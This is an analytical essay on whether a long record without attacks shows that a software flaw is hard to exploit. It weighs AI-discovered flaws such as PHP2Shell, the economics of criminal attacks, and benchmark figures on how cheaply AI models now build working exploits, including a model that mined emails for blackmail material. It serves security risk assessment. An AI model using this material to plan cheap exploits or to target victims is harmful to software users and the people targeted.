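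By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629 of them. Anyone could have read this code, so attackers may have known about some of the flaws, but it would be surprising if they had known about most of them.

#### What the OpenBSD search cost

Carlini and colleagues found the OpenBSD flaw in a run that cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. They made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for a total of under $20,000, and this was the most critical flaw they found. An attacker who wanted it would have had to budget for something like the whole search.

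The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings from the same runs, so the full amount shouldn't be counted as the cost of one flaw. If there were 40 findings, the average cost was at most $500 each, though many were presumably worth less than that to an attacker. The $20,000 doesn't appear to include the cost of having people check the results.

Until recently, nobody could buy a search like this one at any price, although a government or a large criminal group could easily spend $20,000. The 27 years without a known attack are therefore weak evidence about whether such a search would have found the flaw.

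### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take over a web server without a password. The affected versions go back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026). *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) says the flaws are decades old.

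Both flaws concern what PHP does after something goes wrong. In the first, if a request hit PHP's per-request memory limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. In the second, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing to memory that had belonged to an earlier request.

#### What people knew before 2026

People had come close to finding the flaws several times. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026), by Calif, the security firm that reported them, begins in 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found an earlier flaw involving the memory limit. Esser thought publishing an exploit was too dangerous, and two companies developed their own in private. In 2020 somebody reported that very long variables could make PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind. This seemed harmless, and the report had little effect.

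In 2024 a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the underlying memory problem while fixing something else that the auditors had reported, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). (Calif credits the auditors with the find, but the Foundation was paying the developer and is probably the better source.) The security team thought the problem might be exploitable but found no concrete way to exploit it. The audit turned up 27 vulnerabilities, but the auditors still rated the code positively, as heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* (2025) reported.

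The team tried to fix the problem, but each approach had a drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many extensions written by other people. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, and without a known attack there was little pressure to do so. Work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation has since called the delay "a structural failure".

Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026 as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for securing open-source software. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported that the same underlying problem let an attacker take over a server. OpenAI also reported the problem that day, and the security firm Wiz reported more ways to exploit it later in August.

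Suppose an analyst had applied the argument from a clean record to this problem in early 2026. Premise 1 would have seemed true, because PHP's own developers had known about the problem since 2024. Since there were no known attacks, the analyst might have concluded that the problem was too hard to exploit. It was hard in one sense, as Wiz's researchers, whom Sabin quotes, said exploiting it took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". But people with AI tools managed it in less than two weeks once they worked on it seriously.

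Knowing about a bug is different from knowing how to exploit it, so P(known) in the earlier calculation has to be the probability that a potential attacker knew a way to exploit the weakness, or at least had good reason to think one existed. A forgotten bug report doesn't count as this kind of knowledge. Developers who worry about a bug but can't find a way to attack it should count as people who tried. Their failure is some evidence that the weakness is hard to exploit, though only weak evidence if they were busy with other problems.

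An AI search that finds nothing is also limited evidence that there is nothing to find. Earlier in 2026 the Foundation had helped to scan PHP with Mythos, and Calif says it expected nothing critical because "every lab" had already audited PHP with AI. Calif had also looked for leftovers of another type of PHP flaw that year and found none that an attacker could exploit by default. Calif says that asking about Esser's findings from twenty years earlier made the difference, so a person who knew the history had to tell the AI where to look.

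#### The leak and the attacks

The researchers had agreed to keep quiet until the fix was ready, and large web hosts received it early. Two days before the planned release on 22 October, an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News described the flaws, and screenshots of it spread after it disappeared. Daubois (2026) recounts in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that the security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws were real. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. Another company, Chainguard, released software containing the fix before its general release, so attackers could study the changes, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day.

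French public bodies, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline while they prepared for the fix. The fix covered only PHP 8.2 and later. Greig cites Cisco researchers' estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive it.

Attempts to exploit the flaws grew quickly. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands in the ten hours before the release, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Successful attacks were much rarer. By 26 October, researchers had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests on one set of decoy computers, and another researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins on a decoy set up to be easy to attack. There was still no publicly known successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.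 One security firm linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws but then withdrew the claim.

On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to break into a network connected to the US government. That report should be treated with some caution, given the withdrawn claim. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP patched seven more critical flaws in November, one of them caused by an incomplete October fix. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

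#### Whether attackers knew first

According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may be right, but an Amazon decoy computer logged an attempt to exploit the flaws from an anonymised address on 17 October, three days before the leak. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of them. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

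No public evidence shows whether attackers found the weakness themselves or stole the details. By 17 October the researchers, PHP's developers and several large companies had all known about it for some time, so attackers could have stolen the details from many places.

### How often people find the same flaw

If separate searchers often find the same flaws, a flaw that one finds is probably known to others, which makes premise 1 easier to defend. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens and got different answers.

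*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected over about fourteen years. It estimated that outsiders found and publicly disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection each year. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for nearly seven years. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, looked at more than 4,000 flaws in software such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers, and estimated that 15–20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

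Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Ablon and Bogart could see a second discovery only if somebody made it public, so they missed any by spies or criminals who kept quiet. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports, and people who report browser flaws often search the same code with similar tools. Overlap could therefore be more common in their data than among the flaws attackers keep.

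The difference matters if we use these rates to approximate P(known). The table assumes a ten-year-old flaw, a constant yearly rate, a value of 0.95 for the other three factors, and a prior of 50%.

| Yearly rate | Chance that someone finds it in ten years | Probability that it is exploitable, given a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 44% | 38% |
| 15% | 80% | 24% |
| 20% | 89% | 19% |

These are probably too favourable to premise 1. Both studies began with flaws that somebody had already found, mostly in popular software, and the rate may be much lower for flaws in neglected programs. The rate is also unlikely to be constant, because people find the easy flaws early, so those left after twenty years are harder to find.

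AI may also have made the 2017 rates outdated. Calif and OpenAI reported the same PHP problem on the same day. The Foundation calls the reports independent, but Calif was working in OpenAI's programme, so the two searches may have had much in common. If attackers and defenders search with a few similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and a flaw could stay secret for much less time than before.

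### Heartbleed before and after disclosure

When a flaw is announced, everyone learns about it at once, so researchers can see what attackers do when they know about it. A good example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, which many websites use for encryption. It let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years when its discoverers made it public in April 2014.

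Zakir Durumeric and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), estimated that 24–55% of popular encrypted websites were initially vulnerable. They searched traffic recorded on several networks before the flaw was announced and found no attempts to exploit it. Attempts began within 24 hours of the announcement and eventually came from almost 700 sources.

The system had not changed in those 24 hours, so the difficulty of the attack can't explain the two years without observed attacks. The most natural explanation is that attackers didn't know about the weakness. But the recordings covered few networks and only some of the two years, and an attacker who chose targets carefully could have avoided them. Some of the later attempts may also have come from researchers or curious people who had no interest in Heartbleed until it was famous.

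As with Heartbleed, attempts to exploit PHP2Shell rose sharply after the announcement, but far fewer of them seem to have worked. Heartbleed needed only a single malformed message, while PHP2Shell needed a long chain of steps that had to suit the particular server. Announcing a flaw removes one obstacle for attackers, and how many attacks then succeed depends on how much work is left.

### Flaws that intelligence agencies may have kept secret

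Intelligence agencies pay people to find flaws and often have reasons not to reveal them. The US National Security Agency kept the Windows exploit EternalBlue secret until it leaked in 2017. Bloomberg News reported in 2014 that the agency had known about Heartbleed for years, which the agency denied. Skilled people may therefore have already found many of the flaws that AI models seem to have discovered, which would make premise 1 stronger than the public evidence suggests.

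It is hard to rule out that a skilled attacker had already found any particular flaw. Someone at an agency could have known about the OpenBSD bug for twenty years. It is less plausible that skilled attackers had found most of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic disclosed. Even at the higher rediscovery rate, a second searcher finds at most one in five of the same flaws in a year, although an agency that has searched for decades would find more.

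An agency's secret knowledge of the flaw would not by itself support the conclusion. If the agency used the flaw without anyone noticing, premise 4 is false. If it could have attacked but kept the flaw in reserve, premise 3 is false. The flaw was exploitable in both cases. The agency's knowledge would support the conclusion only if its experts had tried hard to exploit the flaw and failed, and agencies don't publish such failures.

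## Whether an attack would have paid a human

Premise 2 is that attacking would have paid. Criminals who want money usually leave a weakness alone if they expect an attack to cost more than it brings in, even when they know exactly how to carry it out. An easily exploited weakness can therefore go unexploited for years.

### Why most internet users escape harm

Many people are careless online and seem to get away with it. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) cites a survey in which 90% of users shared passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet according to estimates from the time, attackers hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5% of users each year, so most people with bad passwords must have avoided this.

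Florêncio and Herley's explanation is that an attacker who goes after millions of strangers doesn't know in advance which of them have the bad passwords. The attacker has to pay for every attempt, including those that yield nothing, so the attack has to make a profit on average across everyone attacked. For an attack on *N* people:

expected profit = (1 − *s*) × (*p*₁*G*₁ + *p*₂*G*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*G*ₙ) − *C*(*N*)

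Here *p*₁ is the chance that the attack works on the first person and *G*₁ is what the attacker would gain from that person, and so on up to the last of the *N* people. *C*(*N*) is the cost of attacking all of them, and *s* is the chance that a bank or other company stops the fraud anyway.

Stealing $100 from a bank account whose password is the owner's dog's name may not pay a human attacker, because few accounts can be attacked this way. Suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their banking password, that a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack works on one person in a million. An attacker would have to look up and try a million people to get $100, which is a hundredth of a cent per person. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same account, and each can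 expect about $1.

Florêncio and Herley chose these percentages for illustration, and treating them as independent may understate the attacker's chances, because people who post about their dogs may be more likely to use the dogs' names as passwords. Still, the chances would have to be far better for the attack to be worth much.

People who use their dog's name as a password are protected because too few others do the same for an attack to be profitable. If half the population did it, the attack might become profitable, and someone who had been safe for years would lose money without having changed anything. Florêncio and Herley conclude that everyone can be careless as long as they are careless in different ways.

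Attackers also ignore workable attacks when an easier one gets them the same money. Researchers found a way to use a stolen European bank card without knowing its PIN. But shops in Europe also accepted American cards, which didn't need a PIN, so Florêncio and Herley thought criminals had little reason to use the method. Criminals may start using the harder attack if the easier one stops working.

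### Attacks that scale

In a *scalable attack*, such as spam or a worm, the cost *C*(*N*) grows much more slowly than the number of targets. In a non-scalable attack, the cost is proportional to the number of targets, because somebody has to do some work for each one. Talking an employee into revealing a password is usually non-scalable, and so is reading someone's screen from nearby.

An attacker who spends time on each target reaches far fewer people than a spammer with the same budget. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) uses a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, it also cost about $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour on each target, paid at the US minimum wage, could reach only 386 people. This attacker would need to make about 900,000 times as much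 per target to do as well as the spammer.

A higher success rate can't close a gap like that. In one experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, 4.5 times as many. But each email in the spam campaign earned only 0.0008 cents. Even if personalising the emails had multiplied their earnings by 4.5, it would have added less than 0.003 cents per email. No person would do the work for that, so a spammer could personalise emails only if a program did it almost for free.

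Attackers who work on each target by hand need unusually valuable targets. Less valuable targets may never face such an attack, even if it would easily work on them.

### Choosing whom to attack

Such attackers also have to find the valuable targets. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley works out how good they have to be at this.

Let *d* be the share of targets worth attacking, meaning those the attacker would get into and make money from. Let *T* be the success rate the attacker needs to break even. For example, if each attempt costs $50 and each success brings in $1,000, *T* is 1/20.

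Attackers can't see directly who is worth attacking, so they have to rely on signs such as a person's job or address. The *true positive rate*, *tp*, is the share of good targets that have the signs. The *false positive rate*, *fp*, is the share of bad targets that have them too. Among *N* people, an attacker who attacks everyone with the signs will attack:

- *d* × *tp* × *N* good targets
- (1 − *d*) × *fp* × *N* bad targets

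If good targets are rare, 1 − *d* is close to 1 and nearly all the attacks are on bad targets. The share of attacks that succeed is then approximately *d* × *tp* / *fp*. This has to be at least *T*, so:

*tp* / *fp* ≥ *T* / *d*

Suppose that one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and that one attack in 20 has to succeed. Then *T*/*d* is 500, so the signs have to be 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. In a city of a million people, there would be 100 good targets. If the signs picked out 50 of them, the attacker could afford 1,000 attacks in total, and the signs could wrongly pick out at most 950 of the other 999,900 people. (The exact ratio here is 526. The approximation gives 500 because it leaves the successes out of the total number of attacks.)

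That is a very demanding standard. Herley compares it with screening mammograms, which detect about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy women, a ratio of 14.5. Doctors achieved this after decades of work with millions of examples. An attacker looking for rare victims has few examples to learn from, because they come only from victims the attacker has already found.

Signs that work well when good targets are common can become almost useless when they are rare. If one person in 100 is worth attacking, signs that are about 890 times as common among good targets identify people who are 90% likely to be worth attacking. If only one in 100,000 is, the same signs identify people who are less than 1% likely to be. (Herley puts this at 0.09%, but the approximation doesn't hold for a probability as high as 90%.)

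In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley calculates how the number of victims falls as good targets become rarer. In one example, a successful attack gains nine times what a failed one costs, and the attacker can tell a random good target from a random bad one 90% of the time. When one person in ten is worth attacking, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of the good targets. When one in 100 is, it reaches only 34% of them. So when the number of good targets falls by a factor of ten, the number of victims falls by a factor of 24. The other 66% of good targets escape because the attacker can't distinguish them from bad targets well enough to attack them profitably.

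Attackers with little money have to be even more selective. If each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success, no matter how much a success would bring in. After 500 failures, the attacker also can't tell whether the plan was bad or just unlucky.

One way around the problem is to get good targets to identify themselves. Herley argues that this is why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria. Sending the first email costs a scammer almost nothing, but somebody then has to correspond with everyone who replies. An absurd story about millions of dollars in Nigeria puts off people who would have become suspicious later, so the scammer wastes less time on them. Herley has no direct evidence of what scammers intend, and some may be copying emails that worked for others, but the story would put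 off the same people either way.

Under this condition, a clean record can be sensitive to the attacker's costs. If AI agents cut the cost of each attempt to a tenth, *T* would fall to 1 in 200 and the required ratio from 500 to 50.

### Turning access into money

A thief who gets into an account still needs *monetisation*, a way to turn the access into money they can keep. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) compares PayPal with the investment firm Fidelity. Fidelity managed $1.3 trillion, about 100 times what PayPal handled in a year. Fidelity's customers logged in with just a username and password, while PayPal offered an extra security device to anyone who wanted one. Yet 40% of phishing sites targeted PayPal in 2007, while the four largest investment firms, including Fidelity, together accounted for less than 1% of phishing attacks.

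Florêncio and Herley think attackers targeted Fidelity less than PayPal because it was much harder to get money out of Fidelity. People used it for savings and rarely sent money elsewhere, whereas PayPal existed so that strangers could pay each other. Another reason may be that a random email was more likely to reach someone with a PayPal account. The difficulty of breaking in can't explain the difference, because Fidelity's login was no stronger than PayPal's.

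#### Why thieves need money mules

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, infer from a US banking rule that stealing money with only a password must be hard. The rule, Regulation E, limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if they report it promptly, and many banks refund everything. If a password were enough to make a transfer that nobody could trace or reverse, dishonest customers could send their own savings to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks couldn't afford to offer refunds if that were possible, so they must be able to reverse or trace most such transfers.

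Thieves get around this with *money mules*, people who receive stolen money and pass it on. Many mules believe they have a real job handling payments for a foreign company. A typical theft might go like this:

1. The thief uses a stolen password to send $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule's.
2. The mule keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 to the thief through a money transfer service, which can't reverse the payment.
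3. The victim reports the theft, and the bank returns the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule.

The victim has lost nothing, the thief has gained $8,100 and the mule has lost $8,100. If the mule can't pay, a bank takes the loss. In effect, the thief needed the victim's money only to persuade the mule to send money the thief could keep.

Mules are much scarcer than stolen passwords. The journalist Brian Krebs, whom Florêncio and Herley cite, says he has interviewed more than 150 mules and that most make only one transfer. Researchers who watched one network of infected computers for ten days found 8,310 stolen bank passwords, a rate of about 300,000 a year. At one transfer per mule, using them all would have required about 300,000 mules a year for that network alone. The technology company Cisco estimated that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every one the available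 mules could handle.

The low asking prices for stolen passwords fit this account. One seller asked $500 for access to accounts holding $10 million, which makes little sense if the seller could easily have emptied them. But asking prices are weak evidence. Florêncio and Herley point out that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale, and that sellers on these markets often cheat, so some of the passwords may have been worthless or invented.

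If a shortage of money mules limits theft, most stolen passwords go unused even though they work. Stealing more passwords, or stealing them more cheaply, would then add little to fraud.

#### Where the argument is weaker

This explanation applies best to Americans' personal bank accounts. *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports Krebs's objection that the main victims of stolen banking passwords were small and medium-sized businesses. Regulation E doesn't protect businesses, so they can lose the money themselves.

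Florêncio and Herley accept that small businesses are better targets, but say there are too few of them to make the thieves very rich. If each year thieves stole $10,000 from 1% of the 1.25 million US businesses with 10 to 1,000 employees, they would make $125 million a year. The 1% is an assumption, and $10,000 is roughly what one mule can move. Krebs had reported thefts of up to $2 million from single companies, although banks often got most of the money back.

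The ways attackers make money also change over time. In the early 2010s, buyers reportedly paid only $100 to $180 for a thousand infected home computers. Herley mentioned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as one more possible strategy. As ransomware later spread, attackers could make money from computers that held nothing anyone else would buy, without needing a mule to empty an account.

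### Attackers who avoid work

Cost can also explain why attackers leave publicly known vulnerabilities alone. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites earlier findings that attacks on the web used only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. Anyone could have read about the rest, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why attackers didn't use them.

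In their model, building an exploit is expensive but continuing to use it costs very little. Suppose there are *N* computers and a share *θ* of them have a certain vulnerability. If their owners patch it at a rate *λ*, the number still vulnerable after time *t* is:

*N* × *θ* × e^(−*λt*)

The attacker's income falls along with this number. Building another exploit becomes worthwhile only when the computers it adds would bring in enough income to cover its cost. A second exploit for the same version of the same program adds hardly any, because it works on the same computers. So the model predicts that attackers will generally use one exploit per version, prefer vulnerabilities that are simple to exploit, and wait a long time before building anything new.

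Allodi and colleagues tested this on about two million attack signatures, records that Symantec's security products made when they recognised an attack. The data, collected in 2013, covered more than a million computers for up to three years. The researchers paired earlier and later attacks on similar computers, noted which vulnerability each attack used, and measured the time between them.

Attackers kept reusing old exploits. Two attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. The later attack became more likely to use a new vulnerability than the old one only after around 800 days. Attackers also mostly used one exploit per software version, although the results for server software were mixed.

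The clearest exception was Internet Explorer 7, where attackers used two vulnerabilities in the same version. The published exploit code for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the code for the other, so the second exploit took almost no work to build. This fits the model well, since attackers had ignored extra vulnerabilities when each required new work.

But reuse doesn't prove that attackers were avoiding work. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that too few people may have had the skill to build exploits, or that attackers may have had trouble finding suppliers for the other parts of an attack. An old worm that is still spreading by itself would also look like reuse, although nobody is choosing to use it. The model also explains only about 10% of the variation in how many computers were attacked. The results are better evidence that attackers left many usable vulnerabilities alone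 than of their reasons for doing so.

These findings also come from attacks on large numbers of ordinary computers more than a decade ago. Allodi and colleagues exclude skilled groups that pursue particular organisations. They note that as the cost of building an exploit approaches zero, their attacker becomes the all-powerful attacker assumed in traditional security advice, who might use any vulnerability at any time. Herley's condition has the same limit, because if attacks cost nothing, every target with something to steal is worth attacking.

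### What a clean record says about cost

If people left a weakness alone because attacking it wouldn't have paid, the absence of attacks shows that the expected gain was less than the cost. The *break-even point* is where the two are equal. An attack below that point may still have been technically easy.

Imagine two weaknesses that each take $200 worth of skilled work to attack. An attack on the first always works and brings in $150. An attack on the second works one time in 100 and brings in $10,000 when it does, so the average gain is $100. Nobody who wants a profit attacks either, so both have clean records, and a defender can't tell from those records which weakness is easier to exploit. If the cost of the work falls to $120, the easy one becomes profitable to attack but the hard one doesn't.

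The break-even point can also be a number of targets. Suppose an exploit costs $100,000 to build and earns $10 from each computer. It needs 10,000 computers to break even, so a program that runs on only 5,000 would have no record of attacks, however insecure it was. If AI agents could build the exploit for $20,000, it would break even at 2,000 computers, and the same program would be worth attacking.

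A record like this can still be reassuring if the attack was far from profitable. With 100 competing attackers, the dog's-name attack earns each of them about a ten-thousandth of a cent per person, so it would remain unprofitable even if it became much cheaper. The record is also reassuring if better hacking wouldn't remove the main obstacle, such as the shortage of mules. But a clean record shows only that the cost exceeded the gain, so anyone who relies on this argument has to estimate the two separately.

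### Attackers who do not need a profit

Florêncio and Herley say their model leaves out people who attack for revenge, curiosity or fame, and anyone who values a target at more than its market price. An attacker who targets one person doesn't need to profit on average across a million others. They can study that person and use whichever method has the best chance of success for its cost, so one bad password may be enough.

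Vandals don't have to turn access into money either. Hackers who spent several hours attacking the journalist Mat Honan got into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they hadn't tried his bank account. Herley thinks they would probably have failed to get any money out of it, but they had already done a lot of damage without taking any. Activists who want attention may also achieve their aim just by defacing a website.

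Florêncio and Herley suggest that it was good news when hackers turned from sport to money. Banks have centuries of experience with fraud, and stealing money and getting away with it is much harder than destroying things. They argue that everyone might have been much worse off if hackers had wanted "mayhem and destruction" instead.

Governments can pay for attacks out of taxes and may want secrets or military advantage, which have no market price. A blackout brings in no money unless somebody pays to prevent or end it. That helps to explain why criminals would leave a power grid alone, but it gives a government at war no reason to do the same. Governments still have limited budgets and a limited number of experts, so they too will leave some weaknesses alone when those experts are more useful elsewhere. The most a government will spend on an attack depends on how much it wants the result.

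## Which costs AI agents lower and which remain

If people left a weakness alone because attacking it cost too much, premise 5 holds only if attacking it would also cost AI agents too much. Agents can do some of the work much more cheaply than people, but other costs depend little on who does the work. We therefore need to know which costs deterred people.

### A formula for the value of an attack

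Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of an attacker who wants money:

value = profit per exploit × number affected − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Suppose an attacker can make $1 from each user of a program. An attack using a $100,000 exploit breaks even at 100,000 users, while one using a $1,000 exploit breaks even at 1,000.

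Carlini and colleagues think this fixed cost is why attackers have mostly kept to popular software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. The same reasoning applies after a break-in. Ransomware attackers treat every victim alike because they don't have time to read each victim's files and work out what that person would pay most to recover or keep private. Attackers have had to choose between studying one target closely and attacking millions crudely, and Carlini and colleagues argue that language models will let them do both.

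Models make mistakes, but that matters less to a criminal than to most users. If 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses about 10% of the value. (The loss is larger if failed attempts alert the defender.)

### Choosing targets at a hundredth of the cost

Cheaper attempts also let attackers be less selective. In the earlier example, where each attempt cost $50 and each success brought in $1,000, the signs the attacker relied on had to be 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. If an attempt costs 50 cents, the attacker breaks even with one success in 2,000, and the signs need to be only 5 times as common among good targets.

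That standard is much easier to meet. Screening mammograms, with a ratio of 14.5, fell far short of the old standard but would meet the new one. In a city of a million people with 100 good targets, an attacker using signs as accurate as a mammogram would pick out 94 of the good targets and about 65,000 of the bad ones. Attacking them all would cost about $32,500 and bring in $94,000. At $50 per attempt, the same attacks would have cost more than $3 million.

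The attacker would still have to choose, because attacking everyone in the city would cost $500,000 and bring in $100,000.

This calculation assumes that the whole cost of an attempt falls a hundredfold. If $5 of the original $50 paid for something AI can't make cheaper, the total would fall only to $5.45, and the ratio would be about 55. That $5 would then be 92% of the cost, so making the AI even cheaper would barely reduce the total. The costs that remain can therefore protect people even if they were once a small part of the total.

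### Experiments from 2025

Carlini and colleagues tested their ideas with models that are now old. To see whether a model could increase the profit from each victim, they searched half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool for spotting sensitive data found just over 300, and slightly under 70% of those it flagged were real. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of those it flagged were real. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and the model cost $60 to $100. They calculated that the model was worth the extra money if each password was worth more than 40 cents.

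A more capable model also inferred from one employee's emails that he was having an affair with a colleague, which would be useful to a blackmailer. Running that model on all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee. Other searches were less productive. The researchers had a model search a million random images from the web, at about one cent each, and ended up with 12 that contained sensitive financial information, at a cost of more than $800 per image found.

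The researchers gave a model the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, to see whether it could find flaws cheaply in little-used software. It reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. The model cost $270 to run, or $90 per serious flaw, plus the researchers' time. They thought this was too expensive to be worthwhile for an attacker, since companies with millions of users pay an average of only $501 for a report of the same type of flaw.

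The researchers reported the flaws to the developers, and only one replied. Probably nobody with the relevant skills had ever looked at most of this code, so we could infer very little from its clean record.

In their May 2025 paper, Carlini and colleagues judged that models would help governments' hackers little because they were not yet as good as human experts at finding or exploiting flaws. That judgement is now out of date. By October 2025, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* was arguing that agents sometimes surpassed elite hackers, and much stronger evidence came the following spring.

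### What an exploit costs

The April 2026 report on Mythos Preview by Carlini and colleagues compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, each model had five attempts at each of 50 known flaws, so the 181 successes involved between 37 and 50 different flaws.

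The test was easier than attacking a real Firefox user. Every attempt started from a crash that somebody had already found, and the testers had removed the browser's *sandbox*, which limits what an attacker can do after breaking in. But both models had these advantages, so if their attempts cost about the same, the cost per working exploit fell by a factor of about 90 in one generation.

Mythos Preview also succeeded against systems with all their defences on. Professional testers said that some exploits it wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked it to find a way to take over a computer remotely, left it running overnight, and had a working exploit in the morning.

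Anthropic's team gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. All these flaws already had patches, and the exploits that the team described needed a permission that most well-secured machines switch off. Mythos Preview also found new Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them over a network.

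#### Cost per success

Larger tests make it possible to estimate the cost of a working exploit, including failed attempts. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent received a description and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to take control of the program or system. With standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120.

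*CyberBinGym* (2026) gave agents software patches and asked them to work out what flaw each patch fixed and then exploit it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 identified the flaw in 88 of 100 cases but exploited it in only 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 identified it in 85 and exploited it in 6.

Dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes gives:

| Test and model | Working exploits | Average cost per attempt | Cost per working exploit |
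|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 of 898 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 54 of 898 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 120 of 898 | $34.55 | $259 |
| *CyberBinGym*, Claude Opus 5 | 6 of 100 | $14.90 | $248 |
| *CyberBinGym*, GPT-5.6 | 20 of 100 | $28.11 | $141 |

The two tests use different tasks, so only results from the same test are comparable. An attempt cost a third more with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4, but a success cost 39% less because the newer model succeeded more than twice as often.

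Some of these costs would be lower for a real attacker, who doesn't care which flaw works. GPT-5.5 took control in another 90 cases through a different flaw from the one it had been given. If those cases are counted as successes, the cost per success was about $148.

But when Wang and colleagues turned on standard defences and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Dividing GPT-5.5's original costs by 21 gives almost $1,500 per exploit, without counting the cost of the second round of attempts.

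Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite the RAND study of zero-days for an estimate that a person took about three weeks to turn a flaw into an exploit. Three 40-hour weeks at $60 an hour would cost $7,200, and a skilled exploit developer may well charge more. On these rough numbers, GPT-5.5 was about 28 times cheaper with defences off and about five times cheaper with them on, for the minority of flaws it could exploit. These tests don't show a hundredfold fall in cost, though one is plausible for newer models.

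#### The $25 WordPress exploit

One case suggests a much bigger fall in cost. In July 2026 Adam Kues of the security firm Searchlight Cyber asked GPT-5.6 to find a way to take over a standard installation of WordPress, the software behind hundreds of millions of websites, without a password, and it found one. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that the search took roughly ten hours and that the flaw was the first of its kind in the core of WordPress for almost a decade. In Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), Kues puts the cost at about $25, a share of a $200 subscription.

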